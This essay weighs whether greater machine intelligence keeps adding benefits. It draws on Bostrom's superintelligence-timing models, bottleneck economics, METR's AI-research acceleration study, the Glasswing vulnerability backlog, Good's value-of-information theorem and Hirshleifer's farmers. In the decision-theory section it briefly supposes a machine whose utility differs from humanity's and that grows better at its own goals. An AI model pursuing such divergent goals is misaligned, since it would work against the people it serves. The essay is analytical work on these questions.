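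Bostrom summed up his advice to utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, as "Minimize existential risk!" An existential risk, in his sense, is one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its future. Speeding up technology could allow more happy lives by letting people settle the stars sooner, but an existential catastrophe could stop them from ever doing so. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny part of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

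This argument needs future lives to count for about as much as present ones. Bostrom allows for some discounting, but an ordinary economic rate would invalidate the calculation. At 5% a year, a benefit 1,000 years away counts for less than a billionth of a billionth of the same benefit today. The argument also assumes that it is a loss if a possible person never exists, which many philosophers deny. On a person-affecting view, we owe concern to people who exist or will exist, and merely possible people lose nothing by not being born. Bostrom recognised in 2003 that someone who held this view would have to care more about speed, because people alive now might die of old age before the benefits arrived.

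### Superintelligence for people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines this second case in detail. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have risky surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, so going without superintelligence is also dangerous.

His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years to live without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everybody at once, then launching it raises life expectancy when:

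(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%, assuming that superintelligence would more or less abolish ageing. If it raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

In practice, people can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom calculated the best delay for different starting risks and rates of progress in safety. A 10% annual fall in risk, for example, means that a risk of 20% becomes 18% after a year. These are some of the results without discounting:

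| Annual fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 6.8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
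| 90% | Wait 8.2 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

If the starting risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 82%, an improvement of one fortieth. But in this model about one person in forty dies each year, so the gain and the loss nearly cancel out and the best delay is short. If the starting risk is 50%, waiting a year raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, an improvement of a tenth, so the best delay is much longer. In both cases, someone who followed this advice would launch when the chance of killing everyone had fallen to just under 19%.

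Discounting makes the advice in this model more cautious, because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. At a 3% discount rate, the two delays grow to 2.6 years and 11.3 years, and the launch comes when the risk is about 15%. With a starting risk of 50% and no progress in safety, the advice changes from launching now to never launching.

Bostrom also considers what happens if safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system. In one of his scenarios, they reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then at 25% for a year, then much more slowly. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years. He therefore often favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before fully deploying it.

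These models differ widely on how long a delay is justified to make AI safer. Cutting the risk of failure from 1% to zero would justify a delay of about 11 weeks if we count only Russell's gains at a 5% discount rate, about five months in Bostrom's simple 2026 model, and over 10 million years in *Astronomical Waste*. Most of the disagreement is about whose lives count and how much the distant future matters, and evidence about AI cannot settle either question.

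The comparison with surgery has limits. A heart patient can refuse the operation, and other people survive if it fails, whereas nobody else can refuse to take part when a developer launches a superintelligence, and a failure would leave no survivors. Adding up years of life can also give results that hardly anyone would accept. A policy certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each would produce 4,200 years of life, against 4,000 if all 100 lived another 40 years. Bostrom's simple model uses the same arithmetic, though it is less objectionable because everyone faces the same risk.

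Bostrom also points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch of AGI than healthy young people, who risk less by waiting. He thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would probably favour an earlier date. But if medicine were about to slow ageing dramatically without AGI, a delay of 50 years might be sensible.

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He deliberately left out future generations, and he lists many ways an attempt to pause AI could go wrong, such as driving the work underground or into the military. Haggstrom nevertheless read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's disclaimer appears sincere, but people who read the paper quickly will probably quote the 97% figure without it.

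These calculations are not independent evidence for premise 2, because they assume that enough intelligence would end poverty, settle the stars or stop ageing, and then work out how much would be lost through delay. That assumption is based largely on what human intelligence has already achieved, so the support for premise 2 depends heavily on whether we have read that history correctly.

### Klotz's evolutionary challenge

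Klotz thinks we have not. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. Organisms without anything like general intelligence have lasted far longer. Horseshoe crabs have survived with little change for over 450 million years, and cyanobacteria, the microbes that filled the air with oxygen, for at least 2.7 billion.

Intelligence doesn't seem to have helped in mass extinctions either. After an asteroid hit the Earth 66 million years ago, about 76% of species died out. The survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to burrow or live in water. Mammals developed larger brains only afterwards. Klotz also cites a study that found larger-brained mammals face a greater risk of extinction, because they have long pregnancies, wean their young late and have small litters.

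The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair. Klotz compares a single species, ours, with "*Limulus* and related genera", a group of species, many of them extinct. The primates would be a better match for that group, and they go back more than 50 million years. Also, 300,000 years is our species' age so far, and we don't know how long it will last.

Klotz's examples are on the list because they survived. The great majority of species without general intelligence have died out, including every trilobite and ammonite, so we can learn little about the odds of survival from a few ancient survivors. We know even less about the odds for intelligent species, because there has been only one, or a handful if we count the Neanderthals and other extinct humans. Klotz accepts that 300,000 years is too short to draw conclusions.

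Survival is also the wrong measure for premise 2, which is about benefits to people. A child who doesn't catch smallpox is better off however long the human species lasts. Horseshoe crabs have looked much the same for 450 million years, but that long survival doesn't make a crab's life better. Klotz allows for this by separating survival value from other kinds of value.

Klotz also argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens the survival of the species that has it. People took some 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. People have also created the risks of engineered pandemics and climate change. Klotz concludes that even AI that did what people wanted could make the problem worse.

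"Only" is probably too strong. Some geologists think cyanobacteria nearly wiped themselves out by filling the air with oxygen, which removed a greenhouse gas and set off an ice age. Intelligence can also remove threats. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. But this is a weak defence of intelligence, because disasters on the scale of the five largest mass extinctions, which were spread over about 380 million years, are extremely rare, whereas people could start a nuclear war at any time.

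Klotz also suggests that intelligent species elsewhere may destroy themselves. If they usually do, that would explain why we have found no sign of other civilisations. As Klotz says, there are many other possible explanations, and life may just be rare.

Klotz infers from all this that the people who want to build AGI should have to show that its risks are manageable. That seems reasonable for a technology that could kill everyone, though waiting can also do irreversible harm, as Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day illustrates. As an objection to premise 2, the argument from self-made threats shows that some of what intelligence has given us is harmful, but not that the benefits came from somewhere else.

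### Culture, cooperation and institutions

Better evidence against premise 2 comes from a passage by the writer Marian Tupy that Andreessen placed at the start of his manifesto. Tupy writes that our species spent its first 290,000 years foraging, that progress was very slow even after farming began, and that living standards rose sharply only from the eighteenth century. People in 1820 had much the same brains as people in 2010, but output per person was ten times higher in 2010, so brains alone cannot explain the increase.

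The changes were in what people could learn from others and how they organised their work. A modern engineer doesn't have to rediscover calculus or invent steel, because earlier generations passed on both. This accumulated culture lets someone of average ability do things that the cleverest person of the Stone Age could not have done alone. Institutions such as schools, courts, companies and scientific journals help strangers share knowledge and trust one another.

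The full benefits of an invention can arrive long after the invention itself. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Scientists improved the vaccine in the meantime, but much of the 184-year delay was due to a lack of money, transport and political will. The final campaign needed the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate during the Cold War, and health workers to trace outbreaks from village to village.

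Andreessen himself writes that markets are by far the most effective way to lift people out of poverty, and that incomes rise quickly even in totalitarian countries when their governments relax their control. If he is right, a change in the rules can produce large benefits without any change in people's intelligence.

He could reply that intelligence includes markets, since he also calls the market economy "a form of intelligence". Klotz similarly includes cumulative cultural learning in the standard account of general intelligence. Premise 2 is much easier to defend if intelligence includes markets and culture. But then better schools or fairer courts would also count as more intelligence, and the premise would no longer give any special reason to build machines.

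Intelligence was certainly necessary, since no set of institutions would have enabled chimpanzees to invent the vaccine. But asking what share of the benefits came from intelligence may be like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its length. A field 100 metres long and 10 metres wide has an area of 1,000 square metres, and neither side accounts for most of it. Adding a metre to the length adds 10 square metres, while adding a metre to the width adds 100. Similarly, the value of extra intelligence may depend on how well people can already share knowledge and cooperate.

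AI could help with those things too. Russell expects general-purpose AI to have access to all of humanity's knowledge and skills, so it would start with the benefit of our culture. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could help countries coordinate and avoid war. But advice on how to cooperate only works if people follow it. Russell says a world in which everyone has a whole organisation of software agents and robots at their disposal is possible in principle, "politics and economics aside".

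## How much good further intelligence would add

Premise 3 of the argument for maximisation, that further increases in intelligence will keep adding benefits, needs its own evidence. Even if intelligence produced most of the benefits that people enjoy today, more of it could add little if something else is now lacking. Watering a dry field raises the harvest, for example, but once the soil is wet, more water does little because the crop needs something else, such as nitrogen.

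In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, borrowed the idea of marginal returns from economics to consider how much more intelligence would help. The marginal return to a resource is the extra output from adding a little more of it while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots, so its marginal return to pilots is low until it buys more planes. Amodei suggested asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon.

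He imagined AI systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then listed five things that could hold them back:

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells take days to grow, however fast a biologist thinks |
| Missing data | Physicists have many theories about particles but too little accelerator data to choose between them |
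| Inherent complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead |
| Human constraints | Clinical trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light |

Chaos severely limits forecasting because small errors grow so quickly. If the errors in a forecast double every day, measurements a thousand times as precise will extend the forecast by only about ten days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

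Amodei still expects a great deal from AI in biology, where he used to work. He guesses that about one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes or see inside cells, drives more than half of the field's progress. He also guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that someone clever enough to see such connections could make many more discoveries. He predicts that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

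The CRISPR example is suggestive, though the connection is easier to see in hindsight. The forecast also implies steep diminishing returns, since millions of tireless geniuses, each thinking at least ten times as fast as a person, would speed up biology only about tenfold. Amodei doubts that they could achieve a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

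### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose that a drug takes ten years to develop. Six of those years go on work that better thinking can speed up, such as designing molecules and analysing results, and four go on waiting for cells, animals and patients to respond. If the thinking becomes g times as fast, the drug takes 4 + 6/g years:

| Speed of thinking | Years to develop the drug | Overall speed-up |
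|---|---|---|
| Today's | 10 | 1 |
| 10 times | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 times | 4.06 | 2.46 |
| 1,000 times | 4.006 | 2.496 |

Faster thinking can make the whole process at most 2.5 times as fast, because the four years of waiting remain. The first tenfold increase in thinking speed saves 5.4 years, the second saves about six and a half months, and the third saves about 20 days.

This example assumes that extra thinking cannot replace any of the waiting. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a standard economic formula that relaxes this assumption. Let β be the share of working time that goes on the tasks AI speeds up, and g the factor by which it speeds them up. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of the other. If people divide their time sensibly, total output rises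 by a factor of:

[βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is 0, the two kinds of work are like bicycle frames and wheels. A factory with 100 frames and 60 wheels can make only 30 bicycles, and more frames won't help. Economists' weakest-link models work this way, and with σ at 0 the formula gives the same speed-ups as the drug example. When σ is 1, the formula becomes g^β, which has no ceiling. With β at 0.6, the results are:

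| σ | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 15.8 | None |

The same formula can describe a whole economy, with thinking as one input and machines, buildings and manual labour as the other. If σ is below 1, AI that only thinks can raise output only up to a limit, however intelligent it becomes. If σ is 1 or more, output can keep growing, although at exactly 1 each doubling of speed still raises output by only about half. Much of the disagreement between AI optimists and sceptics is over the value of σ, which nobody can work out by thinking about AI alone.

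### Thinking and experiments

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argued that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading and thinking about every scientific paper. Somebody also has to run experiments, whose results often conflict and lead to more experiments, and experiments on cells can go no faster than the cells' slow metabolism allows.

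Kelly is probably right about a machine that only reads and thinks. But Amodei has in mind a "virtual biologist" that also designs experiments and has robots or people carry them out, so they disagree mainly about how much choosing better experiments would help. Suppose a disease has one of a million possible causes, and an experiment can test any group of causes and show whether the right one is among them. A researcher who tests the causes one at a time will need about 500,000 experiments on average, while a cleverer one who rules out half of the remaining causes each time will need 20. If each experiment takes a month and must wait for the last to finish, the cleverer researcher will take under two years and the other more than 40,000.

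Intelligence makes an enormous difference here, but only up to a point. Nineteen experiments with two possible results each can distinguish at most 2^19, or 524,288, causes, so no researcher can be sure of finding the right one in fewer than 20. In real biology, researchers cannot test any group of causes they like, and the results are often ambiguous. The speedup from greater intelligence depends on how far today's scientists are from the minimum number of experiments. Kelly gives no reason to think they are close to it, and Amodei's evidence that they are far from it is mostly anecdotal.

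### Using what has been invented

An invention does no good until people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products, each of which moves at its own pace. They argue that where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators can change only so fast. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes them as saying that calling AI normal "is not to understate its impact".

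Electricity is a good example of the delay. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but productivity did not jump until the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around them. A better motor in 1890 would have made little difference. Russell's estimate of a tenfold rise in world output depends especially on adoption, because he assumed that machines would only spread existing knowledge.

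AI has spread faster than electricity did. By July 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI had more than a billion active users, and after six months people were using ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of work as when they signed up. But anyone can open a chatbot in a browser. A hospital that wants software to prescribe drugs has to test it, insure against its mistakes and retrain its staff. The billion users are evidence against a general rule of slow adoption, but only weak evidence about the dangerous areas where Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays.

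### Mathematics

If an AI system writes a mathematical proof in the formal language Lean, a computer can check every step, so the system can find its mistakes and try again at once, without having to wait for results from patients or cell cultures. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Seven weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI proved on the same day that VP and VNP are different, which settled a question from the 1970s about how many steps certain algebraic calculations need (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

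The Unique Games result is itself about the limits of intelligence. Suppose a teacher wants to divide a school into two groups so that as many pairs of enemies as possible end up apart. Finding the best division is NP-hard, but a standard method quickly finds one that separates about 88% as many pairs as the best division. The new theorem implies that guaranteeing even a slightly higher percentage is also NP-hard, so almost certainly no machine, however intelligent, will find a fast method with a better guarantee, though a smarter machine could still do better on particular schools.

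These proofs show that further intelligence can produce large gains in knowledge where nothing else holds it back. It is harder to say how much those gains benefit people. One of the 372 results is a new way to multiply large numbers, which breaks a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. By Aaronson's rough account, the number of steps now grows in proportion to n(log n)^0.9999999999999, where n is the number of digits, instead of n log n. All else being equal, the new method would save less than a trillionth of the work of multiplying two trillion-digit numbers. The result is a major discovery about what is possible, but it will not make anyone's computer noticeably faster.

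People can also learn from the ideas in a proof, but here human understanding became the slow step. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that hardly anyone yet understood any of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found the paper so badly written she could not read it without AI help. Another result, L = BPL, confirmed what experts had never seriously doubted, so most of its value lies in whatever they can learn from the argument.

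### AI research

AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and biology, because its experiments run on computers and often give a clear score, but take time and expensive hardware. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–24. Kwa used this figure to estimate how much more research each person was doing.

If researchers used to spend half their time on coding, and σ is 1, then eight times as much code means 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as much research labour. AI research also needs computing power to test ideas. One model that Kwa quotes makes progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so with the same amount of computing power, eight times as much code would speed up progress by a factor of only 2.83^0.55, or 1.77.

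Kwa's figures are also evidence against the strictest kind of bottleneck. If coding and other research had to stay in fixed proportions, and coding took half the time, researchers could not have used more than twice as much code. Either the proportions are flexible or much of the new code adds little value. Kwa thinks some of it does add little. At METR, for example, people now have AI write things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool for drawing diagrams of a project's tasks. METR (2026) surveyed people about the value AI added to their work as well as the time it saved, because someone can finish many more tasks without finishing more that matter. After allowing for AI being less help with important code, Kwa's final estimate is that AI coding tools make a researcher about 2.5 times as productive, though other people at METR disagree.

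A later study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined the pace of progress itself. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year.

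The estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once we count extra computing power for experiments, which a company has good reason to buy if AI makes its researchers more productive.

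In a model that Kwa quotes and Tadepalli also uses, tripling a company's research labour with AI, with nothing else changed, makes progress 3^0.55, or 1.83, times as fast. If the company also triples its computing for experiments, progress becomes three times as fast. On this view, intelligence is still valuable, but a company that cannot get more chips will gain much less from it.

METR's study is probably the best evidence that one increase in machine intelligence can quickly lead to another. But it measures how fast models improve, mostly on tasks with clear answers, and doesn't measure how much good the improved models do, which is the subject of premise 3.

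### Software repair

AI models have become much better at finding flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In April 2026 the company began Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to its strongest models so that they can find flaws before attackers do.

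Repairs have not kept up. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of Anthropic's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. After removing duplicates and withdrawn reports, Garrity counted 5,276 flaws. Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, reported another 4,866 to the maintainers (the often unpaid programmers who look after the software), and not yet reported the remaining 193. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that since September Anthropic had announced nearly 12,000 new findings but only 15 more fixes.

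People have to check each finding before anyone fixes it. By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months but had reviewed only about 6,000, and it described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity". At that rate, its staff would need almost two more years to review the other 23,000, even if the models found nothing new. Anthropic has since given maintainers a tool to scan their own software and sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to those who asked for everything, which leaves the checking to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, went through 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 did not describe security flaws.

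KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair flaws in their own products without the repairs appearing in it. The 217 fixes it lists are therefore not the project's total. But in open-source software, a model that found twice as many flaws would mostly lengthen the queue of flaws waiting to be fixed. Paying more maintainers would probably do more good, at least for now.

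### Removing a bottleneck

A more intelligent machine might find a way round whatever is slowing it down. Amodei expects other limits to hold intelligence back at first, but thinks it will increasingly "route around" them over time, though it can never change physical laws. In the drug example, thinking 100 times as fast cuts development to 4.06 years, a speed-up of 2.46 times. If better laboratory methods also halved the four years of waiting, development would take 2.06 years, a speed-up of 4.9 times. To make development ten times as fast, AI would have to cut the waiting to less than a year.

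Simulation can replace some slow laboratory work. AlphaFold can predict in minutes the shapes of many proteins that would take months to work out in a laboratory. Predicting how a drug affects a whole person is much harder, and researchers would have to check such predictions against real trials before relying on them. Robots could run many more experiments at once, day and night, but they would not make cells grow faster, so they would help more with finding many drugs than with finishing any one drug sooner.

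Better drugs could also shorten clinical trials. As Amodei notes, many trials are huge because the drugs barely work, and it takes a lot of patients to tell a small benefit from chance. The number of patients needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect. A drug that works ten times as well therefore needs about a hundredth as many patients, perhaps 100 instead of 10,000. But a trial of 100 people would probably miss a side effect that harms one in 1,000.

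More intelligence might have sped up the COVID vaccines much more before the pandemic than during it. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, so a faster designer could have saved only a few days. Testing and manufacturing took most of the year. But the design was quick only because scientists had spent decades developing mRNA technology, and Amodei thinks a lack of support from other scientists delayed that work for years.

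Some bottlenecks exist for good reasons. Asking patients for consent and letting them leave when they want to both slow down a clinical trial. A machine might explain the risks more clearly, but it could not remove this delay entirely without taking away the patients' right to refuse.

Evidence that AI was removing bottlenecks would have to come from the end of the process. In medicine, the time from a drug's first human trial to its approval would fall, without more approved drugs later proving dangerous. Researchers could publish a simulation's predictions before each trial and count how often they came true. In software, repairs would rise along with discoveries of flaws, but the Glasswing ledger shows the opposite so far. In AI research, progress would keep accelerating even at a company whose supply of computing power had stopped growing. A longer list of promising molecules or possible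 flaws would not be enough, because we would expect that even if the bottleneck remained.

Mathematics may be an early case. Translating a human proof into Lean used to be slow, specialised work, which limited how much mathematics computers could check. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November 2026 that AI's ability to do this translation is changing the field. If so, AI has sped up checking as well as discovery, though it has not yet sped up human understanding.

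Premise 3 is therefore plausible if it means that some further increases in intelligence would do good, but much less plausible if it means that every increase would be worth its cost. Suppose that making machines think ten times as fast costs $1 billion, and that each further tenfold increase costs ten times as much as the last. In the drug example, the first increase costs about $190 million for each year it saves, the second about $19 billion and the third about $1.9 trillion. Long before the third, the money would do more good if spent on laboratories or nurses. But patients would still benefit from getting the drug 20 days sooner after the third increase, and the example doesn't show that a faster machine would do harm.

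## When better reasoning cannot hurt and when it can

I. J. Good, who predicted the intelligence explosion, proved a theorem in decision theory in 1967 showing that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. Expected utility is the average value the agent places on the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If greater intelligence works like better information, the theorem suggests that better thinking may bring only small gains but should never do harm, and it is the strongest formal support for the view that more intelligence is always better.

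### Good's theorem

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked why a probability based on everything you know is a better guide than one based on only part of it, when both can be correct. For example, you could work out a horse's chances of winning from the jockey alone, or from the jockey and everything else you know. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reports that Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

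Suppose an investor can either back a venture that is equally likely to make 100 or lose 60, or decline and get 0. If she backs it without knowing the outcome, her expected gain is ½ × 100 − ½ × 60 = 20. If she can learn the outcome first, she will back it only when it will succeed, and her expected gain is ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50. The information is therefore worth 30 to her.

To prove the general result, let P(s) be the probability of each possible state of the world, s, and U(a, s) the utility of act a in that state. An agent that chooses now can expect:

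max over a of Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

If the agent first makes an observation with possible results e, it can choose a different act after each result, so it can expect:

Σₑ P(e) × [max over a of Σₛ P(s|e) U(a, s)]

Let b be the act that the agent would choose without looking. Whatever the result, b is still available, so the best act after seeing e is at least as good as b:

max over a of Σₛ P(s|e) U(a, s) ≥ Σₛ P(s|e) U(b, s)

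Multiplying both sides by P(e) and summing over all the results makes the left side the value of looking first. The right side becomes Σₛ P(s) U(b, s), the value of choosing now, because the probabilities after each result average out to the original ones. So looking first is at least as good as choosing now. Schwarz makes the same point more briefly in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, saying that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

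The gain can be zero. Suppose that the investor can get only an imperfect forecast, which is equally accurate for successes and failures:

| Accuracy of forecast | Value of investing after a good forecast | Value of investing after a bad forecast | What she can expect | Worth of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 80% | 68 | −28 | 34 | 14 |
| 100% | 100 | −60 | 50 | 30 |

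She would invest even if the 60% accurate forecast were unfavourable, so it doesn't affect her decision. A forecast is useful to her only if its accuracy exceeds 62.5%.

*Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) describes the rule that new information never has negative value as a simple case of a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. Anyone with a forecast that is right 80% of the time could turn it into one that is right 60% of the time by reversing one prediction in three at random. Blackwell's theorem implies that the 80% forecast is at least as useful to every rational decision-maker, whatever their aims.

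### What the theorem assumes

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) gives the plain reason for the classical result, which is that an agent who can ignore what it learns is never worse off for having learned it. If company rules forced our investor to follow the 60% forecast, she could expect only ½ × 36 = 18, which is less than she would make blind. Beyond this freedom, the theorem needs four assumptions:

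| Assumption | A case where it fails |
|---|---|
| The information costs nothing, and getting it changes nothing else | Someone lights a match to check that it is dry |
| The agent uses the information correctly | Ulysses hears the sirens and stops believing that the rocks are dangerous |
| The agent's utility is the one that matters | A burglar learns when a family will be away |
| No other agent reacts | An insurer learns that a customer is ill and refuses to cover them |

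The match and siren examples come from Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*. Schwarz adds the example of a reader who looks up the murderer before choosing a crime novel and so spoils the book. We can say that the information had a hidden downside in each case, but then the theorem applies to fewer real decisions than it seems to.

The theorem also concerns only expected outcomes, so information can still mislead an agent on a particular occasion. With the 80% forecast, the investor will turn down a successful venture one time in ten.

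### From information to computation

A more intelligent machine may have no more information than a less intelligent one but work out more from it. Skyrms showed that Good's theorem extends to an agent that only thinks, provided the agent trusts its own thinking. This means that its present probability for any claim must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have afterwards. Someone who is 50% sure of a claim, and thinks an hour's reflection is equally likely to leave them 90% or 10% sure, meets this condition. Someone who is 50% sure but knows the hour will leave them 90% sure does not. Either they should already be 90% sure or they expect the hour to distort their judgement, as Ulysses expected of the Sirens' song.

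Better reasoning can also find options that nobody had considered. These cannot lower the expected utility of an agent that assesses its options correctly, since it can still choose any of the original ones.

The assumption that fails most often is that thinking uses no resources. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) defines the value of a computation as its expected benefit minus a penalty for the time or energy it uses, and recommends acting once no further computation has a positive value. If the investor pays 10 for a calculation that settles her question, she can expect 40 afterwards, but at a price of 40 she can expect only 10 and would do better to invest without it. Even thinking that uses no resources can prevent action. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always learn more in this way and can always postpone its decision, so it will never act if it never turns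 down the chance to learn.

Machines may also use extra thinking badly. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which some language models became less accurate when they reasoned for longer, although similar models stayed accurate on ordinary arithmetic. Those models are now old, and better training may have removed many of the faults. But the theorem does not guarantee this, because it assumes correct reasoning.

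For a single agent that reasons well and needs few resources to compute, more intelligence is never worse by the agent's own standards. But an increase may not be worth the resources needed to achieve it, and it may not benefit anyone else. A machine whose utility differs from ours would become better at achieving its own goals.

### Hirshleifer's farmers

The economist Hirshleifer (1971) showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that true, free information can leave a whole group worse off, even when all its members are rational. For example, two farmers each have an even chance of harvesting 100 tonnes or nothing, and they know that exactly one crop will fail. Each values wealth by its square root, so 100 tonnes are worth 10 and 50 tonnes about 7.07. They therefore dislike risk, and prefer 50 tonnes for certain to an even chance of 100 or nothing.

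Without any news, they agree to share whatever grows, so each is sure of 50 tonnes, worth 7.07. But if both learn whose crop will fail before they can make the agreement, the lucky farmer will refuse to share. Each then has an even chance of a harvest worth 10 or 0, which averages 5. Before the news, each would give up as much as 25 of their 50 tonnes to stop it coming out. Hirshleifer likewise concluded that a community of such people would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet.

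Good's theorem is still correct, but its last assumption fails here. Either farmer could ignore the news, but the other would not, and insurance requires both of them to take part.

Suppose now that only farmer A learns the outcome, and B suspects nothing. A will share when A's own crop is going to fail and refuse when it is going to succeed:

| Who learns the outcome before they can insure | Expected value for A | Expected value for B |
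|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Only A | 8.54 | 3.54 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

A gains from the secret, but B loses more. If B were cleverer, B would realise that A agrees to share only when A's crop is going to fail, and would refuse, leaving them back at 5 each. So B is right to want better reasoning, although it lowers their combined total from about 12.1 to 10.

Whether the news does harm depends on when it arrives and what people can do with it. It does no harm if the farmers have already signed their insurance contract. If an early warning lets the unlucky farmer replant and save at least 18 tonnes, both farmers can expect to gain from it even without insurance. Hirshleifer similarly found that public information helps society when people can use it to change what they produce. Better weather forecasts usually help in this way, so the farmers' example is not a reason to oppose forecasts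 in general.

The more common problem may be that people spend too much on information that only moves wealth around. Hirshleifer gives the example of a horse race that costs $100 to run and produces $5 worth of knowledge about which horses to breed from. The owners run it anyway because each is convinced they will win the bets. A trading firm can likewise profit by using AI to read the news a fraction of a second before its rivals, though the rest of us would hardly notice if the news were read that much later. What customers will pay for AI is therefore an unreliable guide to the good it does. OpenAI's finance chief expects demand for "useful intelligence" to grow, but some of that demand could be for an edge over other people.

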